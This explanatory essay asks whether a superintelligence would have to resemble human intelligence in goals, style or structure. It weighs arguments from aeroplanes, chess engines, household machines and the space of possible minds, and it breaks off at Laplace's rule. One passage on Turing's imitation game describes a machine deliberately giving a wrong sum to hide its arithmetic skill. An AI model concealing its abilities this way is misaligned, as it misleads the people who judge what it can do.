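# Whether superintelligence would have to resemble human intelligence

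## What it would mean for a superintelligence to resemble us

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outdo humans at nearly every kind of mental work. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about what such a system would be like, including how much it would resemble people. Some hold that a mind that capable would need certain human features, such as a body, feelings, consciousness or concepts close to ours. Others expect something alien, and often point to machines that took over an old job without copying whatever did it before, such as aeroplanes, which do not flap their wings, and cars, which have no legs.

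The question matters in practice because people mostly predict other minds by imagining themselves in the other's place. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay published online alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces this habit to our evolution, when the only serious rivals our ancestors had to predict were other humans. The habit is a fair guide to what a superintelligence would do if it would be like us, but could mislead us badly if it would not. People who disagree about whether it would be like us often mean different things by "like us".

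### What counts as superintelligence

In a widely used definition from his 2014 book, quoted by Erler and Müller (2025) in *AI as IA*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a superintelligence as a mind of any kind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across almost every field people care about. He added that he meant to leave open how it might be built and whether it would have conscious experience. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had likewise allowed for a digital computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue. Because the definition could cover both brain tissue, which is materially very like us, and computers, which are not, it doesn't settle how human a superintelligence has to be.

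The definition does imply one resemblance, since a system that outperforms people in virtually all domains can do the things people do. Bostrom's 1998 version explicitly includes social skills, and he did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts across virtually all human activities. By their standard, it would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. They exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, because it does only that. They consider current AI models already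 superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

### Goals, style and structure

A machine could resemble a person in its goals, style or structure. Its goals are what its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. Its style is how it reasons, talks and acts, as seen from outside. Its structure is the internal organization of its mind: the parts, how they represent the world, and how the whole learns. A machine can resemble a person in one of these ways without resembling them in the others, as a chess program does.

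In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played the first game of a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. The machine pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. In at least this one move, Kasparov thought the computer played in a human style. He wrote afterwards that it was "a wonderful and extremely human move", the sort of sacrifice he might have offered himself for a better position later.

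Deep Blue's structure did not match a human player's at all. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* explains that Deep Blue used almost all its computing power to search ahead through possible moves, and rated the resulting positions with a fairly crude formula. It had no trained feel for a loose pawn formation. Its choice reflected the long-term value of the sacrifice because it searched deep enough to find it.

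Goals are harder to compare. Kasparov and Deep Blue both played to win, and in that narrow sense they shared a goal. But Deep Blue did not enjoy chess or want to prove itself the best, and it never acted outside a chess game, so there is little else to compare. Its style also resembled a human's only some of the time. Kasparov won the 1996 match, though he lost the rematch a year later. He attributed his win to giving the computer nothing concrete to calculate towards, which he said left it drifting without a plan. One human-looking move is weak evidence that the next will look human, and even weaker evidence about the process that produced it.

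### Function and mechanism

The chess example relies on the difference between a thing's function, which is the job it does, and its mechanism, which is how it does that job internally. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the standard account of this difference in his book *Vision* (1982). To understand any machine that processes information, he argued, one has to ask what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical material the procedure runs in. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) caution that Marr's levels are different ways of analysing the whole system, not layers of larger and smaller parts.

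A schoolchild and an electronic calculator can compute the same sum when adding up a bill, but they may use different procedures. The child works through columns of decimal digits from right to left and carries the ones, while the calculator may use binary digits. Either procedure could run in pencil marks, silicon or brass wheels. The engineer Daniel Hillis once used Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to build a computer that plays noughts and crosses.

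Function belongs to Marr's computational level, and mechanism belongs to his algorithmic and implementational levels. Much of the debate about superintelligence is about how tightly these levels constrain one another.

A system's behaviour often doesn't reveal how the system produces it. Many cognitive scientists took the way people reason and use language as evidence that human thought manipulates symbols by rules, much as algebra does. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern neural networks undermine many pieces of that evidence, because they behave similarly and may do so without symbols at the algorithmic level. If that is right, a machine could talk like a person and work quite differently, without the difference showing in what it says.

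We can predict some of a system's likely properties from the pressures its task puts on it, an approach that *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. A bird and an aeroplane, for example, both need lift, whatever their wings are made of. If the pressures of general intelligence were strong enough, only one kind of mechanism would work, and every superintelligence would share it with us. How strong those pressures are is an open question that no definition can answer.

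Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that people made too much of similarities in material. Some of his contemporaries attached importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity. Turing replied that Charles Babbage had planned a general-purpose computer in the nineteenth century made entirely of mechanical parts. Since all digital computers can compute the same things, given enough storage and time, he called the shared use of electricity "only a very superficial similarity" and advised looking for similarities of function.

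That holds for what a machine can compute in principle, but in practice the material makes a big difference. Genewein and colleagues point out that anyone can copy a digital system exactly, including its memories, and that many copies can pool what they learn. Neither is possible with brains. Marr's scheme may also treat material too simply. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, objects that his implementational level groups together a system's physical causes and effects, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's interactions with its surroundings. Someone who thinks a mind needs a body will want to separate these.

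### Must, will and should

People who say that a superintelligence would be like us may be making any of three claims, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

The claim that a superintelligence must resemble us covers every possible superintelligence, so a single counterexample would refute it. No superintelligence exists to examine, and a less capable machine that is unlike us proves less than it seems to. Deep Blue refutes the claim that anything that plays chess at a champion's level must think like a champion, but it leaves open whether a system could be good at *everything* without thinking like a person.

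Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that earns the highest possible average score over all tasks a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Its definition describes superb general performance without mentioning people, which is some evidence against the claim that a superintelligence must resemble us. But AIXI is incomputable, so machines could only approximate it, and its definition does not show that anyone could build a superintelligence that way.

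*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* treats the claim that a superintelligence must resemble us as a fallacy with two forms. Some people see that a machine works and conclude that it must be humanlike, while others see that it is not humanlike and conclude that it cannot work. Both inferences assume that any mind that works works like ours, so a single working mind unlike ours would refute both.

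The claim that superintelligence will resemble human intelligence is a forecast about the systems people actually build. The mere possibility of a superintelligence unlike us doesn't refute it, because every one that people build might still turn out humanlike, perhaps because its builders started from human writing. Only an actual superintelligence unlike us would refute it. Until one exists, evidence about how developers make AI can only raise or lower the odds. It also matters whether the forecast covers all such systems or only some. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, an essay from the blog *Windows on Theory*, makes this point about the idea that AI will be a new species. According to the essay, there will undoubtedly be *an* AI eventually that one can regard as an individual creature, but that description is unlikely to suit every powerful AI, or even most of them.

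The claim that a superintelligence should resemble us is advice to developers, perhaps given on the grounds that people could then understand or trust it. Showing that a superintelligence could differ from us, or forecasting whether it will, does not settle whether developers should follow that advice. An objector would have to show that the resemblance would not bring the promised benefit, or that it would do more harm than good. For example, humans can be vindictive, and a superintelligence that shared this trait might use its great power vindictively. The only other way to defeat the advice would be to prove that resemblance is impossible, which would make the advice pointless.

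For all three claims, we also need to specify the respect in which a superintelligence would resemble us. Someone can consistently think that a superintelligence need not share our structure, will probably share our style, and should share some of our goals.

### How developers make a language model

The will claim depends on how people build AI, and the general-purpose systems now in wide use are mostly built around language models. A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network processes a vast body of mostly human text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program then adjusts the numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error, the loss,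 is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. *Metaphors for AI* converts the loss to a probability for two versions of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI described in 2020. The version with 13 billion adjustable numbers had a loss of 1.97, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14%; the version with 175 billion had a loss of 1.73, or 17.7%. Along with this small improvement in prediction, accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers, a skill that nobody had singled out for training, rose from 9.2% to 94.2%.

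A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, which doesn't necessarily make it useful, so developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make the high-scoring kind more likely. The score may come from human raters, from a second model trained to predict what raters would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The source of the score matters for how closely the model resembles us. Human raters reward answers that people like, while an automatic check rewards any correct result, even one reached by a method no human has used. Reinforcement learning may also become a larger part of training. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if developers run short of good text, they may be able to train models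 on data from the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world.

### Turing's objection and Dijkstra's submarine

In 1950, Turing recognized that a machine might think differently from a person. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to two hidden players, one of them a machine, and tries to tell which is which. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. The error is probably deliberate, since a machine would have to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass for a person.

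Turing recognized that the imitation game was hard on the machine. A man who tried to pass for a computer would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate. Turing asked whether machines might do something that should be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He considered this a very strong objection, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the game well. Successful imitation is then good evidence of thinking, but failure doesn't show that a machine can't think. Turing raised the different kind of thinking as a possibility and did not argue that it would come about.

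In *The threats to computing science*, a conference talk in Austin, Texas, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) accused the founders of his field of having confused everybody. He said John von Neumann had drawn wild analogies between computers and brains, and Turing had looked for ways to settle whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra judged "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He was complaining that the question is useless, not predicting that thinking machines will be as unlike us as submarines are unlike fish. Whether we call what a submarine does swimming makes no difference to how far or how deep it can go.

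## The argument from technologies that replaced unlike predecessors

The argument from replaced technologies is that a machine that takes over the work of human minds will do it in its own way, much as submarines move through water differently from fish and aeroplanes fly differently from birds. Dijkstra used the submarine to dismiss the question of whether machines can think, but other writers have used similar comparisons to make this prediction. The argument has no canonical statement, and its proponents differ in how much they conclude from it.

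### Artificial flight

The favourite example is flight. Maurice Wilkes, a British pioneer of computing, used it in his 1968 paper *Computers Then and Now*, which is excerpted on the quotation site AZ Quotes. Wilkes doubted that AI was the right approach to machines that assemble things automatically, because animals and machines are made of different materials and work on different principles. He wrote that engineers who looked to animals for ideas had usually gone astray, and cited early flying machines with flapping wings as an example.

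In their 1995 conference paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford worked out the comparison in much more detail, under the heading "On Computational Wings". They thought copying birds made sense at first because nobody knew how birds flew. An inventor who copied the feathers, the flapping and even the beak could at least find out which of them mattered. The habit lasted for centuries, with flapping wings appearing in Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks and again in a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design.

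On their account, progress came when inventors defined their goals without reference to birds. The Wright brothers split the problem into power-to-weight ratio, lift, sideways stability, and control of pitch and yaw (the nose's up-and-down and side-to-side movement). They solved these one at a time, using unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launch catapults. Even the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, came from experiments with artificial flyers, because a bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest it. Engineers could see that a gull's wing is an aerofoil once they understood what an aerofoil was.

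Hayes and Ford expected a general science of cognition to cover both brains and computers, just as the same aerodynamics covers both feathered and metal wings. In the abstract of a later talk, which Auburn University posted, Ford wrote of "laws of thought" that apply to any reasoner, human or machine. In Marr's terms, the gull and the aeroplane share a computational problem but solve it differently. A superintelligence that differed from us only in how it solved problems would still obey principles that we obey too.

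The difference in mechanism also affected what the machines could do. Aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. They expected a program assembled from the useful techniques of AI to be equally uneven, brilliant at some things and oddly inept at others. They therefore advised their own field to stop treating the imitation of people as its goal. That advice requires only that a different mechanism be available and useful, not that every future AI be unlike us.

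Thirty years later, Banerjee (2025) made the same comparison using newer machines in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*. He cited AlphaGo, the GPT language models, and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that high performance doesn't require humanlike reasoning. He argued that slow neurons, a tight energy supply and limited memory shaped how people think, and questioned whether a machine without those limits should keep the resulting habits. He concluded that AIs needn't think like humans, "at least not in all respects", and that designs combining humanlike and non-humanlike reasoning might be best.

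Banerjee also warned that the comparison with flight may mislead. Flight depends on physical laws that engineers understand well, whereas intelligence has more to do with goals, values and contexts. Engineers can measure a wing's lift without knowing the plane's destination, but judging whether a decision was intelligent is much harder without knowing its purpose.

### Toasters and chocolate rabbits

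*Automated intelligence is not AI* (Grace, 2020), a short essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes machines that took over work people did by thinking. These examples avoid the objection that flight, as a physical skill, tells us little about minds. Someone toasting bread at a fire has to keep looking at it, judge how done it is and adjust, whereas a toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a steady heat source for the right time. A person cleaning an oven identifies the different kinds of dirt and plans how to remove them, while a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of rabbits and skill with a knife, but a rabbit-shaped mould makes both unnecessary.

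In these cases the replacement hardly seems to think. Designing the mould took thought, but nobody would call the mould an artificial intelligence. Grace was challenging the assumption that whatever automates human mental work will be something we would call AI.

She gave two reasons for the pattern. One is that people use whatever is plentiful. You could make toast without judgement by leaving lots of slices at different distances from the fire and eating the one that came out well, but our ancestors had little bread to spare and plenty of intelligence. Whoever automates the job later will use what is plentiful then, such as metal. The other reason is that flexible intelligence is useful for almost everything, so people start with that and build a fixed tool only when the same problem keeps coming up.

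Both reasons limit how far her examples apply. A fixed tool is useful for a problem that recurs, but a superintelligence would have to cope with problems that nobody had foreseen, which a collection of fixed tools can't do. Grace also restricted her first reason to jobs that people automate before they have computers that can act very much like brains. If brainlike computation becomes the cheaper option, people may well use it. Her examples show that a job people do by thinking doesn't always need a humanlike thinker, but they are weaker evidence about what would replace flexible thinking itself.

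### "The usual course of technology"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most confident version of this argument. In *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe how knowing only one example misleads people. Someone who had seen birds but no aeroplanes might think that everything that flies must flap. Someone who knew only human arms might expect a robot arm to bleed when cut.

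Their third example is thinking hardware. After a neuron fires, it has to move millions of potassium ions through its membrane before it can fire again, which takes about a millisecond. A person who knew only brains might take this as a limit on any small computing part, perhaps reasoning that evolution would have produced a faster one if it were possible. But transistors can switch at 800 gigahertz, roughly eight hundred million times as fast. They also don't have to be living cells fed by the blood, as neurons do. Once we know such details, they argue, most facts about the biological version stop mattering. They concede in a footnote that some facts carry over, since you can learn a little aerodynamics from a bird.

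A companion piece, *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, calls such differences "the usual course of technology". It adds Deep Blue to the examples and concludes that steering the world at large "will almost surely follow a similar pattern". It also rejects the idea that AIs must think in the cold, rigid way people associate with computers, so on its view the machine would be unlike both humans and the robots of old films.

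### The premises

With its unstated parts filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. When a technology took over a job from an animal or a person, it usually did the job by a different mechanism.
2. It did so because engineers work under different conditions from those under which animals and people evolved, and the builders of AI do too.
3. Intelligence is a job of this kind. We can describe what it achieves without saying how, and more than one mechanism can achieve it.
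4. So a superintelligence will probably work by a different mechanism from ours.

The catchier versions of the argument leave out the second premise and go straight from aeroplanes to AI. This weakens the argument, because a pattern alone gives us no way to tell whether the next case will fit it. If we know what caused the pattern, we can check whether the same causes apply to AI.

### Why engineers' designs differ from evolution's

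The publisher's synopsis of *Cats' Paws and Catapults*, a book by Duke University biologist Steven Vogel, says that nature and people build in the same air and water, under the same gravity, yet their designs differ sharply (Science Book Day, 2017). People favor right angles and wheels, which are rare in nature. The hinges people make usually have hard parts that slide around each other, whereas a rabbit's ear turns because soft tissue bends.

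Technologies differ from their predecessors partly because they are made of different materials. *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (Vogel, 2003) compares steel with spider silk. Both have a tensile strength of 2 gigapascals, but steel is twenty times as stiff. Silk stretches much further, and a kilogram of it absorbs about 160,000 joules before it breaks, compared with 150 for steel. Silk therefore suits structures that flex and steel suits rigid ones, so a design made for one material can't simply be reused with the other.

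Size also affects which way of flying works best. Lift grows with the area of a wing and with the square of the speed. A bird four times as long, wide and deep as a real one would have 16 times the wing area but weigh 64 times as much, so each square metre of wing would have to hold up four times the weight. To do that, the bird would have to fly twice as fast. Real birds are light enough not to need that speed. *Against Biomimicry*, alevin's blog post on Vogel's book, explains that heavy aircraft do need it, which is why propellers and jets suit them better than flapping does.

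Engineers can also use energy more freely than living things can. Julian Vincent and colleagues compared how technology and biology solve problems at sizes from nanometres to kilometres. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* reports that technology relied on energy about 60% of the time and biology only about 5%. Biology more often relies on structure, the way it arranges a few materials. According to *Bioinspiration*, a review of what engineers can learn from living things, a rigid robot the size of a pony uses about 100 times as much energy as a pony and does fewer things. An engineer with a power socket can accept using that much energy, unlike an animal that has to find its own food.

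The parts of a living thing have to grow and maintain themselves as well as do their main job. A bird's wing bone has to grow from an embryo, keep itself alive and mend when it cracks, all inside a working bird. A factory makes an aeroplane wing before the aeroplane flies, and mechanics replace the parts that wear out.

Evolution also can't discard a design and start again. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the example of the genes that control an embryo's body plan. So many other genes depend on them that a mutation in one can leave a fruit fly embryo without a head, and many of these genes are still the same in flies and humans. Inventors, by contrast, could give up on flapping and try a fixed wing. The difference is one of degree. Engineers also reuse old designs when they have working factories and trained staff, but they can discard a design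 when that is worthwhile.

A review of Vogel's book in American Scientist concludes that features common to natural and human technology point to constraints outside both, while differences may come from history or from small differences in circumstances. If so, we should expect a superintelligence to share with us whatever the job demands, and not much of what came from our ancestry. But Vogel (2006) argued that nature and engineers may use the same shape, such as a cone or a sphere, for quite different advantages. So a feature that turned up in both human and machine minds wouldn't by itself prove that intelligence requires it.

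In the November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Karpathy writes that AI differs from animal intelligence in its physical material, its learning algorithm and how it runs once training ends. He gives most weight to what each is selected for. Animals evolved to survive in a dangerous physical world full of rivals, whereas developers shape language models to imitate text, solve set problems and please users.

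In an earlier essay, Karpathy called language models ghosts to distinguish them from animals. *speaking with ghosts*, by lnebres, quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. Karpathy thought it equally possible that developers would make the ghosts more like animals over time. In an interview excerpted on Willison's blog, he also said that training works "by imitation of humans" and the data they put on the internet. No aeroplane designer imitated birds in a comparable way, so the second premise holds for AI with at least one large exception.

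### How a dishwasher replaces scrubbing

The dishwasher illustrates these causes. A person washing up looks for the places where food has stuck, grips the plate and scrubs. IEEE Spectrum's *Dishcraft Robotics Takes Over Dishwashing From Humans* explains that a home dishwasher replaces the scrubbing with water, heat and time. The basic machine doesn't detect where the dirt is, so it sprays everything with hot water until the food comes loose. The water can be hotter than bare hands could stand, and few families mind if the cycle takes an hour or two.

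Copying the way a person does the job would have been harder. A robot that scrubbed as people do would have to grasp and turn various slippery objects with some dexterity. When the article appeared, robots couldn't do this well enough for commercial use.

The home dishwasher's method is too slow for restaurants, which need their plates back quickly, so somebody or something still has to scrub. Dishcraft, a Californian start-up, designed a machine for this market that scrubbed plates without hands. Kitchen staff stacked the dirty plates in carts. Each plate had a little steel in its base so that a robot arm could lift it with a magnet. A rotating head scrubbed the plate, then a camera system checked it for food in a fraction of a second and sent it through again if it was still dirty.

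When the engineers faced a constraint that people washing dishes also face, their solution moved part of the way back towards the human one. Something similar may happen with minds. A superintelligence would share some of our constraints, such as having too little information and not enough time to consider every option, and there its methods might resemble ours. It wouldn't share others, such as the human brain's small energy supply and the limit that birth places on head size.

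Both machines also do only part of the old job. Someone has to clear the table, scrape the plates and load them, and Dishcraft's customers had to switch to special plates. People made the task easier until a machine could do it, as they did when they built airports for aeroplanes, which can't land everywhere birds can. By definition, a superintelligence would have to do nearly everything we do, including the untidy parts that engineers usually leave to people, and none of the examples so far replaced anything that broad.

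### The space of possible minds

Some proponents support the argument by describing the range of all possible minds. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher, wrote a 1984 paper called *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) describes this space as containing the animal minds on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many.

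Yudkowsky's draft chapter includes a map of the space of possible minds in which all of humanity is a tiny circle. His reason for drawing it so small is biological. Suppose that an organ needs ten genes to work, and that half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that one person has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A complicated organ can't evolve if it works in so few people, so in a species that reproduces sexually, everyone has to have nearly all of the complicated machinery, in brains as well as hearts. People seem very different because we take for granted everything we share. AI designs don't come from a common gene pool, and Yudkowsky suggests that two of them might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

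Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. A claim that every possible mind has some property then has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does has that many chances to be true. In a 2008 post, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky concluded that we should avoid saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

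The number of possible designs is limited evidence that a superintelligence could be unlike us, because the chances that each design could be intelligent without human traits aren't independent. There are infinitely many triangles on a flat page, and the angles of every one add up to 180 degrees. Similarly, if great intelligence did require a body or feelings, every intelligent design would need them, however many designs there were. The number of designs puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims such a requirement, but it can't show that they are wrong.

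We can't predict what developers will build from the size of the space of possible minds. Most of that space would be unlike us, but developers don't pick designs at random. They start from methods they know and data they have, and they keep what sells. Human-like minds could occupy a tiny part of the space and still be close to the designs developers are working on. To make that prediction, we would need to know how likely developers are to reach each part of the space, which a map of the possibilities doesn't show.

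### From possible to probable

The weak conclusion of the argument is that a superintelligence *could* be unlike us. It needs only the third premise, that more than one mechanism can do the whole job of intelligence. The history of technology isn't necessary for this conclusion, though it helps people see that the only mechanism they know of may not be the only one that works. Aeroplanes prove that more than one mechanism works for flight, but they don't prove it for minds, so someone who thinks that intelligence requires a body can accept everything about aeroplanes and still reject the third premise. If the weak conclusion is true, it refutes the claim that a superintelligence must resemble us. Hayes and Ford or Banerjee need nothing stronger to say that developers are free to depart from the human model.

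Yudkowsky and Soares need the strong conclusion, that a superintelligence *probably will* be unlike us. This requires all three premises. It also requires that nothing else leads developers back to a human-like design, as training on human writing might, and that intelligence is similar enough to flight, toasting and washing-up for the history of those technologies to be a guide.

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on that similarity. Suppose that nine out of ten replacements in the past used a different mechanism, and that we are 60% confident that intelligence belongs in the same class as those cases. The chance that a superintelligence will be unlike us is then

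0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × *q*,

where *q* is the chance that it will be unlike us if intelligence does not belong in that class. Nobody knows *q*. If it is 0, the total is 54%, and if it is 1, the total is 94%. Collecting more examples like the aeroplane could push the 0.9 up a little, but most of the uncertainty lies in the 60% and in *q*, and examples from outside AI do little to settle either.

Even the strong conclusion is only about mechanism, and about structure where the two overlap. It doesn't automatically extend to style, because different mechanisms can produce similar styles. Extending it to goals requires a further argument. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect an AI's goals to be strange, but they argue for that separately, from the way developers train these systems. The comparison with aeroplanes can't support that claim, since an aeroplane has no goals of its own.

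## Whether the history of technology supports the argument

The argument from replaced technologies starts from the historical claim that when a technology took over a job from an animal or a person, it usually did the job by a different mechanism. Whether this is true depends partly on how closely we compare the old technology with the new one. We can compare their outward form, their mechanisms, or the laws of nature and other general principles that make those mechanisms work. Birds and aeroplanes, for example, differ in form and mechanism but share a principle.

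### One equation for sparrows and jumbo jets

A jumbo jet doesn't look much like a sparrow, but both stay up by pushing air downwards. Tennekes (2009), in *The Simple Science of Flight*, explains how much lift this gives them. The mass of air that flows past a wing each second is proportional to the density of the air, the speed of flight and the area of the wing. The downward speed that the wing gives this air is also proportional to the speed of flight, provided the wing keeps the same tilt. Lift depends on the two multiplied together, so speed counts twice:

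L = ½ρv²SC

Here L is the lift, ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area and C is the lift coefficient. C covers everything else that affects lift, including the wing's shape and tilt. NASA's *Lift Equation* explains that engineers can calculate C in some simple cases but generally have to find it by experiment.

In level flight, lift equals weight. Tennekes assumes that everything that flies long distances tilts its wings by about six degrees, which amounts to a C of 0.6 for all of them. A house sparrow weighs 0.3 newtons and cruises at 10 metres per second near the ground, where the density of air is 1.25 kilograms per cubic metre. The wing area it needs is therefore

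S = 0.3 ÷ (½ × 1.25 × 10² × 0.6) = 0.008 square metres,

or 80 square centimetres, which is roughly what a sparrow has. A Boeing 747 has 511 square metres of wing and cruises at 250 metres per second, at a height where the density is only 0.3125. Its lift is

L = ½ × 0.3125 × 250² × 511 × 0.6 ≈ 3 million newtons,

enough to hold up 300 tonnes, which is what a 747 weighs halfway through a long flight. The jet is ten million times as heavy as the sparrow, and the same equation works for both.

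Bird wings also work when they don't flap. *The influence of flight style on the aerodynamic properties of avian wings* measured the lift from real birds' wings held still, and most produced enough to carry the bird they came from. The exceptions were members of the duck family. Engineers' theories apply to flapping too. *Physics-based simulations of aerial attacks by peregrine falcons* models hunting falcons using lifting-line theory, a standard tool for aeroplane wings.

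Birds and aeroplanes still fly by different mechanisms. A bird's flapping wings provide both lift and forward push, whereas an aeroplane gets its lift from fixed wings and its push from engines. Their tails also work differently. According to *High aerodynamic lift from the tail reduces drag in gliding raptors*, the tails of gliding owls and a goshawk helped hold the birds up, while the tail of a conventional aeroplane pushes downwards to keep it stable.

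Aeroplanes and birds both rely on lift but differ in other ways, so the claims that they fly in the same way and that they are nothing alike can both be right. Nobody has an equation for intelligence as useful as the one for lift, so it is hard to say how much intelligent systems could differ even if they shared a principle.

### What the Wright brothers took from birds

Hayes and Ford say the Wright brothers succeeded because they defined their problem without reference to birds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks this sort of story is only partly true. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, he points out that the Wrights drew on the work of Otto Lilienthal, who made more than 2,000 glider flights before he died in a crash in 1896. Lilienthal studied birds closely and called his 1889 book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*.

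Brooks also cites James Tobin's history of the Wrights, which reports that Wilbur watched birds and concluded that they roll left or right by changing the angle of their wingtips. The brothers made their machines roll in a similar way, using cables that twisted the wings. In Brooks's view, earlier inventors seemed to have enough lift and engine power but lacked control. If he is right, watching birds may have helped the Wrights with the most important part of the problem.

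The evidence is second-hand, since Brooks relies on a paraphrase of one passage in Tobin's book. Watching birds might also have confirmed an idea that Wilbur already had. Later designers replaced the twisting wing with hinged flaps, which made aeroplanes less birdlike. But Brooks says that the upturned wingtips of modern jets came from further study of flying animals.

Like Hayes and Ford, he points out how much of a bird's job aeroplanes still can't do. They carry us faster and further than a more birdlike machine would, but taking off and landing anywhere still requires a large and very noisy machine. "A little more bird would not be all bad," he writes. The aeroplane is evidence that a mechanism unlike the original can outperform it at *part* of its job.

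### Ten replacements

Aeroplanes replaced ocean liners and long-distance trains, not birds. The table below lists ten cases in which a newer technology took over work that something older was doing. Each case had to involve a job that can be named in a few words without saying how to do it. Each comparison uses an early successful version of the newer technology, not a modern one. A supporter of the argument might pick the first five cases, and a critic might pick the last five.

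| Job | Older | Newer | Outward form | Mechanism | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a vehicle | Horse | Petrol engine | Different | Different | Different |
| Lighting a room | Candle | Filament bulb | Different | Different | Same |
| Taking a message across town | Messenger | Telephone | Different | Different | Different |
| Moving a small boat | Rower | Outboard motor | Different | Different | Same |
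| Keeping food cold | Icebox | Electric refrigerator | Same | Different | Same |
| Seating passengers on wheels | Carriage | Body of an early car | Same | Same | Same |
| Copying a text | Scribe | Gutenberg's press | Same | Different | Same |
| Carrying a road over a river | Timber or stone arch | Iron Bridge | Same | Same | Same |
| Dyeing cloth blue | Plant indigo | Synthetic indigo | Same | Same | Same |
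| Treating diabetes | Pig or cattle insulin | Recombinant human insulin | Same | Same | Same |

Candlelight comes mostly from specks of soot that the flame heats until they glow. A filament bulb also heats a solid until it glows, but with an electric current. The principle changed only with later lamps, such as LEDs, which don't need to be hot to give out light. Oars and propellers both drive a boat forwards by pushing water backwards. An icebox and a refrigerator both cool food with a substance that absorbs heat as it changes state. In an icebox, ice melts, and in a refrigerator, a liquid evaporates inside pipes.

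The car appears twice because it replaced both the horse and the carriage. Its engine works quite differently from a horse, through the expansion of hot gas instead of the contraction of muscle, but many early car bodies were more or less carriages. Some even kept the dashboard, a board at the front that had shielded passengers from mud thrown up by the horse's hooves.

Johannes Gutenberg, who printed his Bible in Germany in the 1450s, modelled his metal type on the formal handwriting of scribes, including its joined letters and abbreviations. The printed page looked much like a handwritten one, although a press had printed it in one go. The Iron Bridge, erected in Shropshire in 1779, was the first major bridge made of cast iron. Its builders joined the parts with dovetails and with mortises and tenons, as carpenters join wood. The bridge carries its load much as a stone arch does, by pressing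 its parts together.

Synthetic indigo, which the German company BASF began selling in 1897, is the same molecule that dyers had been getting from plants. Diabetics used to inject insulin from pigs and cattle, and pig insulin differs from human insulin in one of its 51 amino acids. A version that became available in 1982 is made by bacteria carrying a human gene and is identical to human insulin, so the new technology was closer to the human original than the one it replaced.

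Indigo and insulin also show that making something in a different way doesn't guarantee that it will work differently. The makers of synthetic indigo and recombinant insulin changed almost everything about how they produced these substances, but the substances still work the same way. This leaves a gap in the argument, which relies on the fact that engineers work under different conditions from those under which animals and people evolved.

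Other judgements would be reasonable. If the job were making indigo rather than dyeing cloth, the mechanism would count as different. If we described the principle more loosely, the horse and the engine would work on the same one, because both get their energy by combining fuel with oxygen.

### What the counts are worth

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating how the next case will turn out when we know only how earlier ones did. If *k* out of *n* past cases had some feature, the chance that the next one will have it is

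(k + 1) / (n + 2).

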